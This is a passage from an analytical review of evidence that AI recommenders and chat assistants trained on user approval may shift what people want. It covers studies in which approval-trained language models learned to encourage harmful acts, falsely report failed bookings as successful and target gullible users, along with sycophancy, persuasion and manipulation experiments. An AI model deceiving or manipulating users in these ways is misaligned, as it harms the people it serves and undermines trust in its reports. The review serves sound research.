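$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=g\,(v_t-\pi_t).$$

Under hedonic adaptation, people drift back to a baseline $\bar\pi$ at some rate $h$, whatever the system recommends:

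$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=h\,(\bar\pi-\pi_t).$$

The third effect, operant conditioning, moves people towards items that are better than they expected and away from items that are worse.

These effects change the incentive to shift preferences in different ways. With mere exposure, repeating an item brings the user's tastes to match it, so a system gains by promoting whichever items yield the most once users like them. With hedonic adaptation alone, every recommendation leaves the user with the same next preferences, so the incentive disappears, however long the horizon. If both effects operate, constant repetition moves the user's tastes only $g/(g+h)$ of the way from the baseline to the item, or halfway when the two rates are equal. With operant conditioning, users' enthusiasm rose and then collapsed into boredom when a system kept recommending its best guess, so a system that gave up clicks to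 create that enthusiasm would gain little in return.

Experiments support more than one of these effects. In one study that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional viewing of an invented product raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, three 15-second viewings of a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. So repetition can increase or decrease how much people like something, and a designer can't tell from first principles which will happen with videos or news.

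Their own models also have weak support. They didn't test the models on data from recommender systems, and they don't claim that the models fit such data. They also found no evidence in the psychological literature for the cycles of enthusiasm and boredom, which might be an artifact of their equations. Their criticism reduces confidence in any particular forecast more than in the derivation, which requires only that *some* lasting effect exists.

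"Lasting" is an important condition. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarization never fades. If one right-wing item raises the strong left user's chance of a left-wing click from 0.40 to 0.44, that adds 1.16 clicks over the remaining 29 steps, well above the 0.3 clicks lost by showing the item. If half of the increase faded at each step, the item would add at most 0.08 clicks, and showing it would reduce the total.

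All these simulations also treat preferences as whatever produces clicks. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, preferences are click probabilities. Carroll and colleagues admit that their version captures momentary behavior better than long-term preferences. Such models can't distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they know, so even a perfect prediction of future clicks wouldn't show that anyone's wants had changed.

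The derivations and simulations therefore establish the incentive claim conditionally. If recommendations have lasting effects on users' tastes, and some tastes yield enough more reward than others to make up for the reward lost in creating them, then a system that maximizes its total reward will shift those tastes. Some training methods can produce the same behavior in a system meant to be myopic. The influence claim is an assumption of all these models, and none of them tests the occurrence claim. The models support the generality claim across learning algorithms, but not across the different ways real people might respond.

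## Language models trained on user feedback as a new test

Almost everyone who warned about preference manipulation had feeds in mind, as did most of the researchers who built simulations of it. Finding out whether the problem is limited to feeds requires studying other systems, such as ChatGPT and other chat assistants. These run on large language models (LLMs), which write their own replies instead of ranking other people's posts. But a company can still train them on users' approval, for example by rewarding replies that earn a thumbs up.

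### Why a new kind of system is a better test

Suppose that feeds do gain by changing their users, and that this problem is equally likely to be general or limited to feeds. If another group studies feeds and finds the problem, that doesn't help decide between the two, however independent the group is. The group would be just as likely to find the problem either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Now suppose that researchers train a chat assistant on users' approval and look for the same behavior. Say the probability that they find it is 0.8 if the problem is general and 0.3 if it is limited to feeds. Finding it then raises the probability that the problem is general from 0.5 to 0.73. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how this experiment, unlike another study of feeds, can rule out what Schupbach calls a rival explanation.

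Testing a claim on a new kind of system also guards against hindsight. Most critics had already heard the accusations against social media when they explained how feeds were changing people, so their explanations were bound to fit them. Nobody could have adjusted a claim made in 2019 to match the behavior of assistants released years later.

How new the test is depends on whose version of the claim it tests. Pariser's filters and Zuboff's markets in predictions have little to do with an assistant that someone pays for and asks for advice. But Krueger's group wrote about systems that learn from people's feedback in general, and Russell presented feeds as one example of a much wider problem, so their versions always covered assistants. Their prediction could still have failed, which matters most, but its success would be less surprising.

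If the claim is general, an assistant trained on approval should learn to win approval in ways that don't help the user. It should also change what people want when their wants are easy to change and doing so increases the reward. The effect should be stronger when training rewards approval over a longer period, and it should disappear when a change in the user can no longer affect the reward. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a long-term comparison in which people using an approval-trained assistant changed no differently from people using the same assistant trained another way. Flattery alone is weak evidence for the claim, because a system that considers only immediate approval would flatter people too.

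### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this prediction. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked with simulated users, and more than 100,000 opening messages covered four kinds of conversation. Another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best sixteenth of the conversations as if they had earned a thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as if they had earned a thumbs down. They trained the model to favor replies like those in the best conversations, then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

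| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encourage it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
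| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks, which makes the user more likely to do it |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the original model, developed the same problems.

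In the therapy and politics conversations, the user already held the wish or opinion that the model encouraged. The booking and advice conversations come closer to preference manipulation. Asking a user whether they really want to visit New York in this weather can make them easier to satisfy, because someone who no longer wants to go has no reason to mind a failed booking. When the researchers used another model to filter out conversations with harmful behavior, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of wanting them.

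In the advice conversations, simulated users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model was therefore rewarded for influencing a user's choice, much as the toy recommender was rewarded for converting users to sensational items. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, since people who give in to a harmful temptation don't reliably end up happier with their assistant.

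They also don't claim to have shown lasting preference change. They call the behavior "feedback gaming" because they thought the older term, "feedback tampering", suited deeper and longer-lasting changes in users' preferences or values. Their conversations had only one or two rewarded steps. They tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than before. They attribute this to their training method, and better methods may well produce a different result. The experiment therefore leaves the prediction about longer horizons untested.

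### Finding the susceptible users

Most people probably wouldn't give good feedback to a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2 percent were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating the others properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

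The model's notes on each user made the gameable ones easier to identify by describing them as gullible or too dependent on their therapist. In follow-up experiments, the researchers replaced or removed these clues. When the only difference was favorite color, the model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable and people who liked blue as not. When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of its conversations with gameable users, but also in 20 percent of those with everyone else.

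Half of the users in the follow-ups were gameable, which makes targeting much easier than if such users were rare. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2 percent of users are gameable, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the model needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 49. The difference between 75 and 20 percent corresponds to a ratio of only 3.75. A model could therefore target a rare group if it had notes about each user, or if a few users showed very clearly that they were gameable, but a short conversation would usually not be enough. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

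Assistants that remember their users are therefore the more worrying case, and some researchers want them to adapt much further. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for assistants that keep learning from each person's ratings, corrections and engagement. Gârbacea lists psychological manipulation and "value lock-in", in which a system fixes a person's present values, among the risks, but considers both manageable. Like the engineers who steer users towards new films, Gârbacea takes the influence seriously and does not want to discredit the technology.

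### How much depends on the simulated users

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll said the team chose to train on user feedback partly because it expected this to produce more manipulation. The team also decided which users were gameable and what those users would reward. Carroll and his co-author Anca Dragan had already worked on preference shifts in feeds, so their study isn't a separate origin of the claim.

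The prediction could still have failed, because the original model hardly ever gave the replies that would earn the most approval, and the training method could find them only by random variation. Williams and colleagues were surprised by how quickly it found them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether training on approval will find and exploit a weakness in users. The share of real people with that weakness is an assumption of the experiment, as it was in the simulations of recommender systems.

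Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from real people. In a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from about the same time, training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues consider this a cautious estimate of what could happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can't exploit their particular weaknesses. Wen's result supports the prediction that models learn to win approval they don't deserve. But it doesn't show that models change what people want, because the effect on raters was a false belief about an answer.

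As with Krueger's populations of learners, choosing between models can favor a change in users even if training rewards only the next reply. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which two models each help 100 users write a routine email. Both produce a usable email 90 percent of the time, but the second model's emails are excellent far more often. Users who receive an excellent email trust the model with something harder next time, so most of the second model's requests in the next round are hard. Only 72 percent of its replies are then usable, compared with 83 percent for the first model, even though the second model is as reliable on routine emails and much better at hard ones. A company that tested both on live users and counted usable replies would keep the worse model because its users made easier requests.

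Li draws on the literature about recommender systems that change preferences, so this extends the earlier argument and is not another independent discovery. The users in the example may also want the same things throughout. They ask for harder emails because they have learned what the model can do.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings can favor more agreeable replies.

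According to OpenAI, the update had done well in the company's usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

This is better evidence than another critic's warning because OpenAI had no wish to embarrass itself, and because the users and their ratings were real. The evidence supports the prediction that training on approval favors replies that please people without helping them. It is less certain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and presented the ratings as a likely cause, not as one it had isolated in an experiment.

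Users in the trial apparently liked the flattering model, as we might expect if flattery easily wins approval, but within days many people found it annoying or alarming. The complaints may have come mostly from users who weren't susceptible to flattery, while susceptible users may have gone on enjoying it. OpenAI's account describes the model's replies, so we can't learn from it whether anyone wanted different things after a few days of talking to the model.

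### Pleasing people without changing them

*Sycophancy* in a language model is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A common test asks the model a quiz question, then asks it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If the hint makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer, the model is being sycophantic. The user's opinion is a fixed part of the question, so the test measures a change in the model's answer and nothing about the user. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth increases sycophancy, which is also a finding about the model's answers.

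A sycophantic model gets approval by fitting its replies to the user's existing tastes. This may weaken the incentive to change those tastes, since a user who is already delighted has little more approval to give. Constant agreement might make people more set in their views, but testing that would require a study of people.

Sycophancy also doesn't always come from training on approval. Williams and colleagues note that earlier research left it unclear how much comes from that training and how much from the text models first learn from. A catalog of sycophantic replies would therefore be weak evidence for the incentive claim and no evidence for the influence claim.

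### A brief shift in values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did measure people's values, in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They recruited 200 American adults, who each wrote advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed text, written by the same models, that set out the considerations. The researchers told the assistants to help people think without recommending anything, and did not name any values in the instructions.

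The questionnaire measured how much importance people gave to personal goals, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. People who had talked with an assistant moved towards personal goals relative to the group that only read the text.

| Assistant | Shift, in points on a six-point scale | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
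| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in about six minutes, the differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points and were no longer significant. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group, which kept drifting slowly towards personal goals, and the rest came from a fall among the people who had used an assistant.

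A shift this brief could still affect someone who makes a decision right after the conversation. But it would barely help a system that optimizes over many conversations, because only a lasting change can raise later scores.

Nobody had trained or instructed these assistants to shift anyone's values, so the experiment supports the influence claim but not the incentive or occurrence claims. It also gives some reason to doubt that training on user ratings would favor replies that shift values in this way, because people's ratings of their assistant did not significantly predict how far their values moved. With 150 people, though, the study could have missed a modest connection.

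The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models may share a Western emphasis on personal goals, since all three moved people in nearly the same direction. But people in the conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the extra thinking might have contributed. The shift came mainly from participants rating achievement and status as more important. They gave concern for other people almost the same raw scores as before, so it fell only in relative terms.

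### Attachment over a month

Longer use can have effects that don't appear in a single session. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking towards its user. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, and moderately relationship-seeking versions had the largest effect.

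Distress at being separated from the assistant rose by 1.92 percentage points a week across all versions. It rose by a further 0.61 points a week for each unit on the researchers' relationship-seeking scale. Over four weeks, that comes to about 7.7 points for using any version of the assistant, plus 2.4 points for each unit on the scale. But people found the assistant less appealing as the weeks went by.

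Among the results about assistants, this comes closest to a preference shift. Learning more about what the assistant can do wouldn't easily explain why people missed it more while enjoying it less. A company that scored its assistant on return visits could also profit from the change, if people who dislike being without an assistant come back more often. But the researchers set how strongly the model sought a relationship, so the model didn't learn this behavior through reward. They also point out that growing attachment and fading novelty are normal in healthy human relationships, so the combination needn't be harmful. Since distress rose even among users of models that avoided forming a relationship, much of the increase may have come from habit.

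### Rare cases in real conversations

Experiments with volunteers leave out most of what people do with assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a single week in December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation had distorted a user's view of reality or led them to act against their own values. It found distorted views in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720) and actions against the user's own values in 0.018 percent (about 270). At the study's illustrative volume of 100 million conversations a day, the same rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 cases daily.

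These figures are hard to compare with the preference-manipulation claim because a distorted view of reality is a changed belief rather than a changed preference, and the person might have formed it without the assistant. We also can't tell from the rates whether training on approval made such conversations more common. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups of users models that differ only in their training, then compare the conversations.

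The study does show that the risk is spread unevenly. Technical work such as software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations but very little of the risk. An assistant that had learned to target a small group of susceptible people would produce a pattern like this, but so would one that treated everyone alike and sometimes talked with someone in a crisis. Small experiments can't easily distinguish these two cases. If 2 percent of people were susceptible, that would be only about three of the 150 who talked with an assistant in Rahman's experiment, and even a large change in those three would hardly have moved the average.

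## What agreement allows one to forecast about more capable AI

Russell called social media "just a foretaste" of what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Widespread agreement about this problem in present systems does not show, without further premises, that it will be worse in more capable ones. Many people who accept Russell's account of present feeds also accept his forecast.

### Four missing premises

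The forecast assumes that companies will score future systems on human responses, and that these systems will optimize those responses over longer horizons than current systems do. It also assumes that influence over people grows with capability, and that defenses, including people's own resistance, won't keep pace.

Agreement about today's feeds doesn't directly support any of these premises. What companies reward in ten years will depend on their customers, rivals and regulators, and someone who studied Facebook in 2018 has no special knowledge of those. Horizons will depend on whether long-term training works well enough to justify its cost. The premise about influence is about how influence changes as AI becomes more capable, but evidence that a feed changes its users shows influence at only one level of capability. The premise about defenses compares two rates of change, and measuring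 a feed's effects doesn't establish either rate.

The agreement offers some indirect support for forecasts about more capable AI. Companies chose to score feeds on engagement, so they may well score later products on something similar. If feeds change people, that also shows that people can be changed.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four premises a probability of 0.7. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 0.24. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.7, and if strong influence tends to provoke strong defenses, it could be below 0.24. Proof that present feeds manipulate their users would change these figures only if it changed the probability of a premise. More capable systems could manipulate people even if present feeds don't, since steering the user had no advantage for the toy recommender until its horizon and influence were both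 large enough.

### How persuasiveness grows

The best evidence about influence comes from experiments in which researchers tell language models to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

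They tested the effects of a model's size, measured by the computing power used to train it, and its *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape how it replies. They also varied the model's instructions and what it knew about the listener.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the computing power, models with identical post-training | 1.8 |
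| A version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade best, open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to match the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. Among commercial models, whose post-training varies, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. A company could therefore release a larger model that is no more persuasive than its last one, or make an existing model much more persuasive without enlarging it.

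One of these changes closely resembles optimization on users' responses. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion, then had the persuader send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o. Scoring a system on how much it changes people can evidently make it better at changing them, though here, as in Chollet's loop, somebody had chosen that goal.

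The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on risks from AI, also gives an increase of about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. It takes the figure from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it isn't a second estimate. Forecasters who extend the same trend can agree closely and still all be wrong if the trend changes. The increases must eventually shrink because the scale ends at 100, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that human psychology sets a limit much sooner. A forecaster who used only the results for commercial models would have predicted hardly any growth.

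Total influence also depends on how many people use a system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, weekly users of ChatGPT grew 3.5-fold in a year, from 200 million to 700 million. A tenfold increase in computing power would raise the 9.4-point average effect in the 2025 experiments by only about a sixth. Most conversations with ChatGPT aren't attempts to persuade anyone, but the comparison suggests that present systems could gain influence faster by reaching more people than by using more computing power.

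### Better than expert persuaders

Much the same team then compared models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026 and since revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

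Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. They practiced against the model, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The model still led by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

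The models therefore seem to have won mainly by supplying more information, not by understanding the listener deeply. People can only read so fast, so a model that already writes faster than anyone can read won't gain much by writing faster still. Further growth would have to come from something else, such as choosing better claims.

Most of the influence also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A long-horizon system can benefit only from the influence that remains, though 1.9 points is quite a lot for a single conversation of about 14 minutes. The experiment can't show whether daily conversations would add up to a much larger effect or whether people would tire of the arguments.

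### Persuading without being told to

In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the models what to argue. The ability to persuade makes unprompted steering possible, but it doesn't show that a system would steer people whenever doing so raised its score.

Google DeepMind researchers came somewhat closer to testing this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They studied conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In one condition, they told the model to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In discussions of public policy, another model found such tactics in 30.3 percent of replies in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second. A model can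 thus use manipulative tactics without being told to, although the researchers had still given this one its goal.

The extra tactics seem to have achieved little. On public policy, both versions influenced people more than one-sided information cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. A forecast based on how often models use manipulative language could therefore be wrong about how much they influence people.

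Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, removed the hidden goal as well. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, messages from simulated users who disagreed with various claims, and counted how often it argued for the claim without being told to persuade. The unmodified model did so for 91 percent of harmless factual claims, so much of this "unprompted persuasion" was probably ordinary correction. The researchers then trained it on about 1,000 arguments about harmless topics, none of which used deliberate falsehoods. Afterwards it argued for conspiracy claims 59 percent of the time, up from 23 percent, and for plainly harmful claims 4 percent, up from zero.

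This is a reason to expect side effects if companies train assistants to sell things. But Chang and colleagues tested one small model and measured its attempts to persuade, with no real person involved. The model was also trained to copy arguments and got no reward when a user changed, so the result doesn't support the incentive claim.

These experiments mostly measured opinions. Someone who supports a policy after reading 37 claims about it may still want the same things but have new beliefs about how to get them. The donation experiment in the 2026 preprint has the same ambiguity, because the model was instructed to explain what donations achieve. People who talked with the model gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither group's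 new donations showed a detectable effect.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a month-long study of attachment to assistants, gives better evidence that people's wants changed. Relationship-seeking versions of the model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 percentage points. People who felt more distress at separation also had stronger intentions. This could reflect a cycle in which use creates demand, but the researchers found only an association. They didn't vary how capable the model was, so a forecaster can't infer from their result whether more capable models would create stronger wants.

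### What companies will reward, and over how long

Companies commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then favors replies that this model scores highly. To that extent, companies already score systems on human responses, as the premise assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the method may reward models for manipulating users, and notes that many companies have begun to put sponsored content in chats or use AI sales agents.

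But companies also train models on tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. Changing what a user wants doesn't help the program pass. A more capable model could come mostly from this kind of training, in which case it wouldn't have a greater incentive to change people. The incentive depends on how much of the reward is based on human approval, which could rise or fall.

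The premise about horizons has weaker support. The person who compares two replies for a company is usually not the one who will later use the assistant, and training doesn't reward the assistant for what that person wants next month. The ability to work on long tasks doesn't change this. A system might spend a day planning and writing a program, but if its reward depends only on the finished program, nobody's future tastes affect that reward.

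A company would have to follow the same users over time and reward its assistant for how they respond later. Some companies have a motive to do this because their income depends on renewed subscriptions, and assistants that remember their users make it easier. But the data might be hard to learn from. Li's simplified model multiplies how strongly a reply affects the user's next request by how strongly a request affects the reply. Longer conversations make a comparison between two assistants more precise if the product is below 1, but less precise if it is above 1, because small accidental differences then grow exponentially.

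If that pattern holds for real users, assistants that strongly influence them would be the hardest to improve using long-run results. A company with hundreds of millions of users could average out much of the noise, but a smaller company might not learn which assistant had created the more profitable tastes.

### Whether defenses keep pace

People can resist manipulation better when they see it happening. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the chat window highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the assistant's objective than those of people who saw no warnings.

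This is a large effect, but the researchers had built the manipulative assistant themselves. A tool for ordinary assistants would first have to find out whether there was a hidden objective to disclose. The warnings also concern emotional tactics such as flattery and false scarcity, while the models that beat the debaters relied on large numbers of claims. Participants in the 2026 preprint could hardly tell which claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

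Simpler measures have done worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that labeling text as AI-generated hasn't reduced manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as easily deceived. Training models to be truthful can reward deceptions that are harder to detect. Perhaps labels fail where the highlighted warnings succeeded because a label tells readers that an AI wrote the text, but not what the AI is trying to do.

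Limiting a model's message length and speed removed its advantage over the debaters, and companies could impose such a limit without defining manipulation. But it would make assistants much less useful for almost everything else, so few companies would adopt it voluntarily.

Other defenses change what the company measures. Li points out that an assistant can raise its success rate by steering users towards easier requests, and that a company can prevent this by comparing assistants on a fixed set of requests. This removes the incentive to steer users when a company chooses between models, but it doesn't help if training itself rewards later responses.

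A company could also limit preference shifts directly, as Carroll's group did by penalizing them in simulation. *Constructive Alignment*, which treats the problem as one of controlling how preferences develop, describes difficulties with any such limit. It distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. An assistant that left someone's values alone could still strengthen a craving, so a limit on one might miss a change in another. Measurement can also alter preferences. People like a medical treatment more when a question gives the number of patients who survive rather than the equivalent number who die. Part of any apparent shift could therefore come from the questionnaire.

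Users and competitors provide some unplanned protection. Users complained about the flattering GPT-4o within days, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the effect of any one source, much as Hayek said about advertisers. But competition for attention can also make things worse, as Harris argued. Competing campaigns may also all depend on a few models, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 preprint that the companies behind those models could then influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

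AI may strengthen defenses too. Shah suggested that human fact-checkers can't keep up partly because people enjoy creating controversy more than checking facts, and that an AI fact-checker wouldn't have this problem. He described this as unreliable armchair reasoning. The premise that defenses will fall behind has little more support, because nobody has yet measured both manipulation and the defenses against it over several generations of models.

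### Russell's inference and Shah's objection

Russell's inference that a more intelligent algorithm would do more to change people is right in one respect. A better optimizer comes closer to the best available policy, so it is more likely to change people if that policy involves doing so. In Krueger's news service, population-based training increased the change in users' interests only among learners that had become fairly accurate.

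But a more capable system is also better at serving the tastes people already have. In the toy case, a better recommender would gain nothing from converting a user if it could find items the user would click on just as often without being converted. For Russell's inference to work, the reward from changing people must grow faster with capability than the reward from understanding them. That may happen with some products and not with others.

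Shah thinks the central problem with advanced AI is that it will act deliberately and make plans in situations it has never encountered. Recommender systems don't do this, so he expected that researchers would learn little from work on them about systems that do.

His objection works better against the evidence from feeds than against the incentive claim. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, software found a steering strategy by trial and error, so the incentive doesn't depend on planning. But the size of the effect could depend heavily on it. A recommender has to learn from many similar users which sequences of items work. A system that can plan might use general knowledge about people to work out how to change a new user's preferences. Measurements of feeds can't show how well that would work.

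If we can learn little about planners from feeds, then the finding that one-sided YouTube recommendations changed few opinions is also little comfort about planners. Shah's objection is weaker for chat assistants, some of which already act as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such agents can do research, buy things and contact other people while influencing someone.

Shah also distinguished a recommender that polarizes people as a side effect from a tool built to persuade. He was confident that such a tool would eventually be possible, and the persuasion experiments have confirmed this. He was much less sure that people would build such tools, that they would work well in practice, or that AI defenses would fail against them.

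### Sorting the forecasts

The derivation supports the forecast that the incentive will recur wherever a system earns reward from people's later responses and can increase that reward by lastingly changing what they want. A companion app that remembers its users and learns from months of return visits could easily meet these conditions, while a model rewarded only for passing software tests would not. Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests that training can find such opportunities quickly when they exist.

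Forecasts of how large the changes will be, and when, need separate evidence. The 2025 and 2026 experiments measured paid participants' opinions, mostly after one conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside such settings. It judged that the risk could rise sharply as training improves and people become more dependent, or level off because of real-world complications. To forecast better, researchers would have to assign people to successive models from one company for several months, with the same reward throughout, and check whether the newer models caused larger and more lasting changes in what people wanted.

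Neither the agreement about feeds nor the experiments support a forecast that such manipulation is inevitable. Companies choose what to reward and over what period, and regulators can constrain those choices. For a catastrophe, the changes would also have to be seriously harmful, affect a large share of people or a few with great power, and persist after others noticed them. Someone might expect a catastrophe for other reasons, such as the possibility that advanced systems will deceive the people who oversee them, but would need evidence for those reasons.
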